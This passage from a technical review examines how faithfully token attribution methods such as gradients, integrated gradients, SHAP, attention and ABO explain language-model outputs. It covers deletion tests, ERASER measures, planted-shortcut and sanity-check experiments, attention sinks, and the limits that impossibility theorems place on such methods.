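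Deleting almost any words damages a text, so a method's deletion curve is hard to interpret without the curve for random scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares the two on two sets of film reviews and a set of yes/no questions. The test deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer flips. Averaged over the curve and the three datasets, the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters flipped 23% of the time when tokens were deleted in random order and 25% when they were ordered by integrated gradients. Value zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, did best at 29%. On the longer film reviews, integrated gradients and plain gradients did slightly worse than random. The methods differed more clearly from random scores on the insertion test,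 where a lower flip rate is better. Most methods had a rate of about 15%, compared with 21% for random scores.

Deletion tests favour methods that compute their scores by deletion. Huang and Chan point out that value zeroing should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures changes in probability. But the effects of deleting single words do not determine the effect of deleting several together. In Captum's golf example, where either the job or the city was enough on its own, leave-one-out would give both low scores, so they would be deleted last, and a deletion curve would reveal the mistake.

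The curves use only the order of the scores. Squaring all the positive scores would leave the curve unchanged, so a good result does not show that a token scoring 0.8 has twice the effect of one scoring 0.4. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure called infidelity, which compares the change that the scores imply with the actual change. An infidelity of zero means a perfect prediction, but other values can only be compared within one experiment because they depend on the scale of the target and the strength of the changes to the input.

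### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that sort texts into categories. Let r be the set of highest-scoring tokens in a text x, and let P be the model's probability for the category that it chose on the full text:

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the output depended on the selected tokens. Sufficiency, by contrast, should be near zero, which means that the selected tokens alone nearly preserve the output.

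Suppose a model rates a review positive with a probability of 0.90, and the two highest-scoring words are "superb" and "moving". Deleting them lowers the probability to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results. If the review also contained "brilliant", deleting "superb" and "moving" might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would drop to 0.02, although the model might still be using both words. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the scores are wrong or that the remaining words are enough to support the prediction.

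The result also depends on how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging. They tested a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and got these results on film reviews:

| Scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
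| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods clearly beat random scores here. On reports of medical trials, where an older model performed poorly, removing random tokens changed nothing and even the best method reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.046. Deletion had so little effect there that scores could hardly predict it.

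On a set of reading-comprehension questions, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was more confident when it saw only the words LIME selected than when it saw the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or a handful of disconnected words may have made the model behave strangely. The score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Text with holes

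The main objection to deletion tests is that they give a model text unlike anything in its training data. BERT was trained partly to fill in masked words, so masking a word gives it a kind of input that appeared in training. A generative model is trained to continue ordinary text. If its output changes after a deletion, the change may be due to the loss of the word or to the unnatural sentence that remains.

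*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of valid changes within a stated tolerance. Masking is valid only if the model was trained on masked text, so most deletion tests of generative models are invalid by this standard.

Many programs replace a deleted token with a neutral one to keep the length of the text the same. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found that this can make matters worse. They measured how improbable a model found 200 original sentences from film reviews, and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. They compared two versions of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. One had extra training on the review task, and the other was the general-purpose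 version that follows instructions. When the gradient norm chose the words to replace, the shares of abnormal sentences were:

| What replaced the words | Trained on the task | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New words from an editing model | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| A token for unknown words | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| A mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Nothing (words hidden from attention) | 0.1% | 80.9% |

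Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the low figures in the middle column by the extra training, which makes a model less sensitive to the style of a text. The figures do not mean that the altered sentences read naturally. The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods did best. All the ways of removing words ranked the methods similarly for the task-trained model, but only the editing models gave similar rankings for the general-purpose model. So a published ranking of attribution methods may depend on how the testers removed the words.

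#### Fluent replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's remedy is to have a second language model rewrite the important words. They trained this editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, together with the correct label, so that it learned to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. The test then runs as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second-choice label.
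3. If the model's answer does not flip, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

Better scores should let the editor change fewer tokens. For the task-trained Gemma on short film reviews, the editor had to mask an average of 45% of the tokens with random scores, 34% with the gradient norm and 46% with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh sampled the slopes at only five points, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues used. The differences were smaller for the general-purpose model. On short reviews, the editor had to mask 41% of the tokens with the best method and 45% with random scores. On news articles with four possible topics, no method consistently beat random scores.

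These results are discouraging, but the test is not very sensitive. A flip depends on the words the editor inserts as well as those it removes, and an editor that can insert "terrible" almost anywhere does not need to change the word the model relied on to cause a flip. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. The 50% limit narrows the differences further.

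Another, older remedy is to retrain the model on partly erased text, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one whose scores are being tested.

#### Equal amounts of information

Another remedy keeps the blanks but makes them less abrupt. Soft versions of the two ERASER measures treat each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token's embedding. They then measure how far the model's next-token distribution moves:

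soft sufficiency = (D_blank − D_kept) / D_blank

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D_blank

D_kept is the movement when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, D_removed is the movement when they tend to be removed, and D_blank is the movement when every embedding is zero. High values are good on both measures, and soft sufficiency is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Huang and Chan found that this procedure rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On long film reviews, random scores, which contain no information about the model, kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency. Value zeroing kept 8 words and got 0.032. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 keep 42% of the tokens on average. With α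 = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which keep 60%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

With the amounts equalised, every method beat random scores on sufficiency for the Llama model, at 0.46 to 0.51 against 0.43 over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, attention, value zeroing and ReAGent were slightly below random scores, which got 0.78. The best result, 0.92, came from Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. They had chosen how many layers it uses on each dataset by its performance on these same measures, which probably helped. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, all the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52, with random scores at 0.50. Results were similar for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with three of the seven methods below random on comprehensiveness.

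Where methods beat random scores, the test's target share was generally above one half. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods misorder the top few tokens. Either way, a reader who glances at the darkest words in a heatmap is relying on the part of the ranking with the weakest support. Their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it still blanks out embeddings, so the altered inputs remain unlike natural text.

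The same bias probably affects some earlier results. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) respond to the objection about unnatural inputs by adding noise to each token's embedding. They keep the noise weak enough that the model's answer doesn't change, and score each token by how much the answer's probability falls. They report that this method beats nine others by a wide margin, but they used soft measures without equalising the amount of retained information.

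### Agreement with human highlights

DeYoung and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring words were the ones a person would pick. For seven datasets, annotators had marked the parts of each text that support the correct answer. The agreement column in the table for film reviews measures how consistently a method ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones. On the film reviews, attention agreed best with the annotators and LIME agreed little better than random scores did, yet LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. LIME agreed best with annotators on two of the other datasets, but the film review results are enough to show that agreement with people is a poor substitute for a test on the model.

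Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use grammar instead of human annotators to decide which words should score highest. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular, so "consultant" should score higher than "parents". If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, "parents" should score higher. This improves on human highlights because the expected answer depends on what the model predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. On difficult sentences of this kind, the scores for a Transformer model passed 72% of the time with plain gradients, 85% with integrated gradients and 90% with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

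In one example, a smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. All three methods may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on that noun, in which case the scores were faithful and it was a mistake to expect the subject to score highest.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a language model as the judge in place of a human reader. They give it the highest-scoring half of the words in a prompt such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" and have it predict the next word. They kept only prompts that the original model had completed correctly, so a judge trained on facts about basketball can predict the right word whatever the original model relied on. They class this as a test of plausibility.

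### Planted shortcuts

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends planted evidence because it supplies a known answer about the model's behaviour, which human highlights cannot. Bastings and colleagues created such evidence by inserting made-up tokens into real texts and setting the labels by a fixed rule. If the tokens are called A, B and C, the rules were:

- A alone means one label and B alone means the other;
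- A and B determine the label only when C is also present;
- A before B means one label, and B before A means the other.

They enlarged each dataset by 20% with these texts, then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the mixture. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single made-up tokens into ordinary texts so that one token alone would predict nothing.

Bastings and colleagues first checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts whose labels depended only on a rule, the models trained on the mixture were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so no other words in those texts could have helped. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking.

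For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 0.87 in the worst. Gradient × input had a precision of only 0.29 to 0.59. Integrated gradients matched gradient × input when the baseline was all zeros and mostly did better when it was a mask token. For the LSTM, the order was almost reversed. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but the gradient norm typically found only one token of each pair. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm cut precision from about 0.99 to about 0.4.

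A good result here is stronger evidence than a good deletion curve, because the researchers know what the model relies on. But it applies only to the type of shortcut and model they tested, and the models were small English classifiers with two possible labels. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) continues this work by using word scores to detect shortcuts, and compares integrated gradients and LIME with a method based on the attention heads that respond to shortcuts. A related test for newer models hides one relevant fact in a long irrelevant text.

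Planted-shortcut tests also come closer than deletion tests to testing prediction on new inputs. The single-token rule holds for every text containing the token, so a developer who notices the token in a heatmap can predict the labels of new texts that contain it. Under the order rule, however, a heatmap that ranks A and B first gets the top score even though it doesn't show that swapping them would reverse the label.

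### Randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps change when a model loses what it has learned. They used image classifiers, so the scores were for pixels rather than tokens. In one test, they replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's heatmaps stay the same, they cannot be describing what the original network learned.

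Plain gradients changed substantially and passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the parameters were randomised. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the scores had a similar ranking by absolute size. But when they included the signs, the correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

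Later work suggests that the test is less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed the test on these images. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that good scores should depend on the model's parameters, but argues that a method can fail for other reasons. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the result can depend on the task and on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the scores.

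*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that apparently responded to emotion. The result came from running many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with a BERT model whose parameters are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some measurements of the model's internals correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its internal representations predicted this with some success. The demonstration does not involve token scores. For those, the paper relies on earlier work, including that of Adebayo and colleagues.

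The paper recommends also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because a result more extreme than all of them has a p-value of 1/21. The paper calls passing this test a low bar. Two methods that contradict each other about "eastwood" could both pass if each gives a random network different scores from the trained one.

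### What a pass implies for a forecast

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer a chosen set of questions about it, and measures its quality by its average error on those questions. Incompatible explanations can do equally well on one set of questions but give very different answers to others, so a test supports only predictions of the kind it checked.

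For example, the ablation scores for "not good" are −4 and −1. When either word is deleted, adding the remaining word's score to a constant of 3 gives the correct rating. When both are deleted, only the constant is left, so the formula predicts a rating of 3, but the true rating is 0. The scores also provide no basis for predicting the rating of "not terrible".

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests all use altered copies of the input that produced the scores. A good result supports the prediction that deleting high-scoring words from a prompt will usually affect the output more than deleting random ones. The published figures are averages over hundreds of texts, so they support only this general prediction and do not identify the individual heatmaps that fail. Fluent replacements make the altered copies more like real edits, but with these replacements, attribution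 scores did little or no better than random scores on a general-purpose model.

Unlike most, Ding and Koehn compared scores across different sentences. "The nun bought the son a gift because she" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because she" differ only in their nouns. Ding and Koehn assume that a model handles both in the same way, so a faithful method should produce similar patterns of scores. For the Transformer, the correlation on sentences of this type was about 0.76 with SmoothGrad and 0.52 with integrated gradients. For a QRNN, a type of recurrent network, SmoothGrad passed the grammatical test on 79% of such sentences but its correlation was only about 0.2, so scores that look right on each sentence can still vary a great deal between sentences that seem equivalent.

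A high correlation between the scores for two sentences would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse scores, but it doesn't show whether the scores predict the model's output. A method that didn't use the model at all and always highlighted the first noun would also get a high correlation. A test of prediction would use the scores for the first sentence to predict the model's output for the second, then run the model to check.

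## When the highest-scoring tokens are uninformative

Someone who uses a heatmap to predict a model's behaviour will probably start with the highest-scoring tokens. In many prompts these are a comma, a label such as "Question" or an invisible marker at the start of the text, and it is hard to infer anything about the next prompt from them. A high score can be wrong because the token has little effect on the output, and a more accurate method would correct that. But a score can also be correct, because removing the token would change the output, without indicating which answer the model will choose. Greater accuracy doesn't help when a token does the same thing in every prompt.

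### Attention sinks

The best-understood wrong scores come from attention weights. Attention sinks, the tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning, arise in the following way:

1. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to one, and only the differences between the raw scores matter. If ten tokens all have a raw score of −5, each gets a weight of 0.1, just as if they all had a raw score of +5. A head therefore cannot switch itself off by giving every token a low score.
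2. When the text contains nothing relevant to a head, the head still has its full weight to distribute.
3. During training, one token acquires a high raw score by default. Suppose the first token has a raw score of 4 and nine others have 0. The first token then gets a weight of 0.86 and the others about 0.016 each.
4. The value vector of the first token is short, so the head adds little to the model's calculation despite the large weight.
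5. If one of the other tokens is relevant and has a raw score of 8, it gets a weight of 0.98, and the first token's weight falls to 0.02.

The sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to, but full stops and separators can also be sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had one. The figure was still 91% when the input was random tokens, so we can learn almost nothing about the text from a large weight on the first token.

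Gu and colleagues also trained models with a form of attention whose weights do not have to add up to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters, which is good evidence for the explanation above, though only up to that size. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they prevent information from different tokens from mixing too much as it passes through many layers.

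The shorter a sink's value vector, the less the sink adds. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured these lengths in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. In one model, value vectors had an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. At these lengths, a sink with three times the attention weight of an ordinary token contributes slightly less than that token does.

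Researchers had also noticed this pattern in older models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that BERT gives large weights to separators, full stops and commas, but that these tokens' vectors are small enough to cancel most of the effect. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) studied LSTMs on three datasets where punctuation made up 11% or 12% of the tokens but received 23% to 34% of the attention. They suggest a different cause, which is that the LSTM's internal representations of the words were so similar that shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the predictions.

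A sink that adds little can still be important to keep. Deleting the first token in the example above raises the weight on each of the nine irrelevant tokens from 0.016 to 0.11, so the head mixes in seven times as much of each. Zhang, Xie and colleagues note that dropping the start marker can substantially worsen a model's performance, especially on long texts. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output. A large ablation score for the first token may therefore be correct, even though a large attention weight exaggerates what the token adds.

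The start marker can also dominate other kinds of score. *ADAG* (2026) traces the activity of individual neurons in a Llama model back to the input tokens. For neurons in the later layers, most of the attribution went to the start marker. The paper suggests that attention sinks may be responsible and leaves the marker out of its results.

### Misattribution in long prompts

Showing that a score is wrong requires a prompt in which the relevant words are known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, built such prompts by hiding one useful sentence in a long irrelevant text. A typical prompt has four parts:

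- a system prompt, which tells the model to give short answers based on the document;
- a long irrelevant passage, such as an essay about taking earplugs to an island off Maine;
- a secret message within the passage, which says that the password for "the zone of Hagazin" is "Yin";
- a question at the end asking for the password.

They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every token with "Yin" as the target. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the secret message and the question. They averaged it over different positions of the message and compared each method with uniform scores, which treat all tokens alike. The results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, in percent, were:

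| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO (their own method) | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

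TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, and TDD tracks how the model's predicted distribution changes along the prompt. On inputs of 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put more than 94% of their total score on irrelevant text. On an older Llama model with 4,000 tokens, gradient × input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence breaks.

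These figures make some methods look worse than they are. Only about 72 tokens in each prompt are relevant, so in a longer prompt the small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up to a larger total. Dividing each hit ratio by the ratio that uniform scores would give corrects for this. AT2 gives relevant tokens 2.8 times their uniform share at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000, so on average they stand out more in the longer prompt. A heatmap shades each token by its own score, so someone reading it might still find the password. The gradient norm gives relevant tokens only 1.4 times their uniform share at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 times at 10,000, so its heatmap would be of little use at either length.

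The hit ratio is also too generous, because it counts the whole system prompt as relevant. A method that put its entire score on the opening words "You are a helpful" would get a perfect result without finding the password.

#### Optimising the attention

Attention bias optimization (ABO) came out of an experiment with contradictory messages. When a prompt contained three different passwords, the model usually chose the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a constant to the raw attention scores of the second message. As they increased the constant, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched.

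ABO gives each token i an adjustable constant αᵢ, which it adds to that token's raw attention scores in every head and layer. It then looks for the constants that minimise:

−log P(target) + λ × Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards constants that make the target more likely. The second is a penalty that discourages raising attention to tokens that do not help. In it, σ converts each constant to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The resulting constants are the attribution scores.

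ABO had the highest hit ratio for all three models and at every length. In a more practical test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had models answer questions about the rest. With 95% of the tokens deleted, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 51% of the questions correctly with ABO's scores, 36% with AT2's and none with uniform scores. With only half deleted, accuracy was about 81% with either ABO or AT2, 80% with the gradient norm and 46% with uniform scores. Even the gradient norm can therefore identify a lot of text that is safe to delete, which you would not expect from its hit ratio.

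ABO is only a partial remedy. At 10,000 tokens, it still puts about 85% of its score on irrelevant text. Its scores can vary between runs, and each new prompt needs its own optimisation. ABO finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, but the model may not have relied on those tokens. The main test covers only the retrieval of a fact stated in full in one sentence.

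### Labels and instructions

A label in a prompt can have a large effect on the response without containing any evidence for the answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, scores a token by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown. It calculates the second probability by averaging over every possible replacement, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. In a prompt laid out as a "Sentence" followed by a "Question", both labels received high scores. However, the paper tests only seven prompts on eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Scores were lower when a tokenizer split a label in two, as happened with "Passage" in every model shown.

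In one of its examples, a small Llama model read a passage saying that the Cassini space probe launched in 1997, followed by a question about the launch date. The model gave the right year, but in a garbled series of fragments. The token "age", the second half of the label "Passage", had a negative score, and the model preferred the token "entence" in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", or even to "Passentence", the model gave the year in a complete sentence. The score had pointed to a useful edit, but the edit changed only the form of the answer, so the score would not help anyone predict what date the model would give for another spacecraft.

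Chat models have their own markers. Huang and Chan had to end their Llama prompts with the markers that normally open the assistant's reply, because otherwise the model might not answer in the required one-word format. Removing such a marker could change the output a lot, but the marker is the same for positive and negative reviews.

#### A label that never changes

Suppose a model classifies short restaurant reviews, and every prompt ends with the label "Sentiment:". Without the label, the model tends to continue the review instead of classifying it. The probabilities for its next word are:

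| Prompt | "positive" | "negative" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was superb. Sentiment: | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The food was superb. | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.902 |
| The food was awful. Sentiment: | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| The food was awful. | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.902 |
| The food was. Sentiment: | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

With the log-probability of the model's answer as the target, the ablation scores are:

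"Sentiment:" in either review: log(0.90 / 0.09) = 2.30

"superb" or "awful": log(0.90 / 0.49) = 0.61

The label scores almost four times as high as the adjective, and both scores are correct. Deleting the label makes the answer ten times less likely, so a developer who plans to delete it can use its score to predict that the model will stop classifying reviews.

The label's score is 2.30 whether the answer is "positive" or "negative". If the model calls 60% of all reviews positive, someone who knows only that the next prompt contains the label should still put the probability of "positive" at 60%. The adjective has a smaller effect on the probability of the answer but determines which answer it is. If the scores were computed for the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities (a contrastive target), the label would score zero, "superb" about +2.4 and "awful" about −2.4.

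#### Prices and instructions

Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, since revised to cover newer models) reports a similar result in simulated market research. Each prompt asks a model to choose between two flights, such as one that costs $200 and takes five hours and one that costs $350 and takes two. Sixteen versions of the prompt vary the prices and travel times. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces, mostly single words, and estimated each piece's Shapley value for the log-odds of answering "A".

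For the flights above, the prices and travel times together received 11% of the total absolute attribution with Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta. They would have received 8% if all 49 tokens had scored equally. The highest-scoring token was the "B" at the end of the instruction to answer with "A or B". Across the sixteen versions, that instruction typically received about 40% of the total.

In ten of the sixteen versions, one flight is better in at least one respect and worse in neither. Muse Glimmer and the three other models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9, so inferring from the scores that the model mostly ignores the flights would give a bad forecast. The instruction is the same in all sixteen versions, so its high score cannot explain why the model chooses "A" in one and "B" in another.

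The prices also scored low because a Shapley value averages over versions of the prompt in which most words are missing and a price means little. Removing any one price or travel time from the complete question changed Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times as much as that item's Shapley value. The $350 had a Shapley value of −0.03, but removing it changed the log-odds by 1.5. Mohammadi therefore reports the effect of removing each piece alongside its Shapley value.

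A low score can mislead a forecaster too. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered a small Gemma model's probability of choosing the $200 flight from 0.92 to 0.56, yet the sentence received only about 1% of the attribution.

### What the remedies may hide

The most common remedy is a skip list, a list of tokens to leave out. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* lists the markers in Llama's chat template, the start marker, and some formatting symbols, including a newline marker. The researchers keep these tokens in place when removing others and exclude them when comparing scores. The main text gives punctuation as an example of what to skip, but according to the appendix, the main experiments keep punctuation and common words because these may reflect how the model has learned to reason.

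A skip list is reasonable for comparing scores within a fixed template, but using one assumes that format doesn't affect the answer. Mohammadi found that adding five blank lines after the flight question lowered the small Gemma model's probability of choosing the $200 flight from 0.92 to 0.59. A skip list that includes newlines would hide this effect. Longer lists are riskier, and some standard lists of common words include "not".

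Format tokens can also carry information from elsewhere in the prompt. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave models four solved examples followed by a new text to classify. They controlled which parts of the examples the model could attend to while it processed the new text. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters averaged 36% accuracy over six datasets without the examples. Attention to the content words in the examples raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, while attention to template words such as "Answer:" raised it by 31.

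The word "Answer:" is the same in every example, so its text cannot distinguish the examples. Bai and colleagues present evidence that the model gathers information from the content words and stores it at the positions of template words. An attention-based method that skips "Answer:" would therefore omit a position through which the examples influence the prediction.

Some researchers remove the sinks and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) does this for a translation model from Meta. For four African languages, only 9% to 17% of the model's attention to the source sentence went to content words, so rescaling multiplies those words' weights by 6 to 11. Elsewhere the paper gives the share as 30% to 35%, which would make the factor about 3. A heatmap of the rescaled weights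 is easier to read, but it no longer shows how small the original weights were. If a head attends almost entirely to the sink because nothing in the sentence is relevant to it, rescaling makes its small remaining weights look like a strong preference.

Another option is to subtract each token's average score over many inputs. In the restaurant example, "Sentiment:" has an average of 2.30, so its adjusted score is zero. The result depends on which inputs the average covers. If "superb" scores 0.61 in every review that contains it and the average covers only those reviews, its adjusted score is also zero. The subtraction would then remove the words with the most consistent effects, which are the most useful for prediction. Averaging over all reviews, and counting a missing word as zero, avoids this. If "superb" appears in one review out of a hundred, its average is about 0.006 and its adjusted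 score is about 0.60.

Even then, subtracting the average scores hides any bias that all the prompts share. Suppose an instruction makes "positive" more likely by the same amount in every review. The instruction's adjusted score would be zero, but a developer planning to reuse the model with a different instruction would want to know about this effect. The averages also depend on which prompts are included, so adding prompts with a different layout would change the scores for the old ones.

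Larger units can reduce the problem by joining a label to the words that give it meaning. Mohammadi tested this with a Qwen model on the sixteen flight questions. The typical share of the credit that went to units containing the prices and travel times was:

| Units | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| 49 separate pieces | 19% |
| 10 phrases, such as "costs $200" | 41% |
| 4 prices and travel times, with everything else as one unit | 65% |

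The model and the questions were the same each time, so the share depends heavily on how the researcher divides the prompt. Part of the increase comes from neighbouring words, since the score for "costs $200" includes the effect of "costs". The last row treats the rest of the prompt as one large unit, so words in it that favour "A" cancel out words that favour "B", which makes the rest of the prompt look less influential than it is.

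Larger units also combine effects that support different forecasts. If the label "Question:" and the question about Cassini form one unit with a high score, we can't tell from the score which of them mattered. The label might well have the same effect in any prompt with the same layout, but the question's effect probably would not recur in a prompt about another subject.

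## Why a score for one input need not hold for another

Even when a token carries real evidence and its score is accurate, the score can still poorly predict the model's behaviour on another prompt. Every method computes its scores from the model's behaviour on or around one prompt. A gradient measures the effect of changes smaller than any text edit can make. An ablation score measures the effect of one deletion, and a Shapley value averages the effects of many deletions, all from the same prompt.

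Dave's prompt has five scored parts, so it has 32 versions, with all, some or none of the parts present. Running the model on all 32 would be enough to calculate every ablation score and Shapley value exactly, but it wouldn't show what the model does with a prompt that puts Dave in Boston. Two models could give the same outputs on all 32 versions but different outputs about his hobbies for the Boston prompt. How much we can infer about the Boston prompt from the 32 results depends on how complicated the model is.

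### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour near an input. The theorems cover every method with two properties:

- completeness, so that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline;
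- linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The user in the theorems wants to know what happens when one feature moves a short distance from its current value and the others stay the same. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the chance of approval. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success in the worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the other. Their main theorem is:

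specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so no rule for reading the attribution scores can beat guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the short interval the user asks about. Second, the set of possible models must include models that show either behaviour inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

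The proof works by changing the model where the user isn't looking. Suppose that a feature has the value 10, the baseline value is 0, and the user asks about values from 9 to 11. Two models depend only on this feature and follow straight lines between these points:

| Value of the feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | −5 | −5 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 (actual input) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 |

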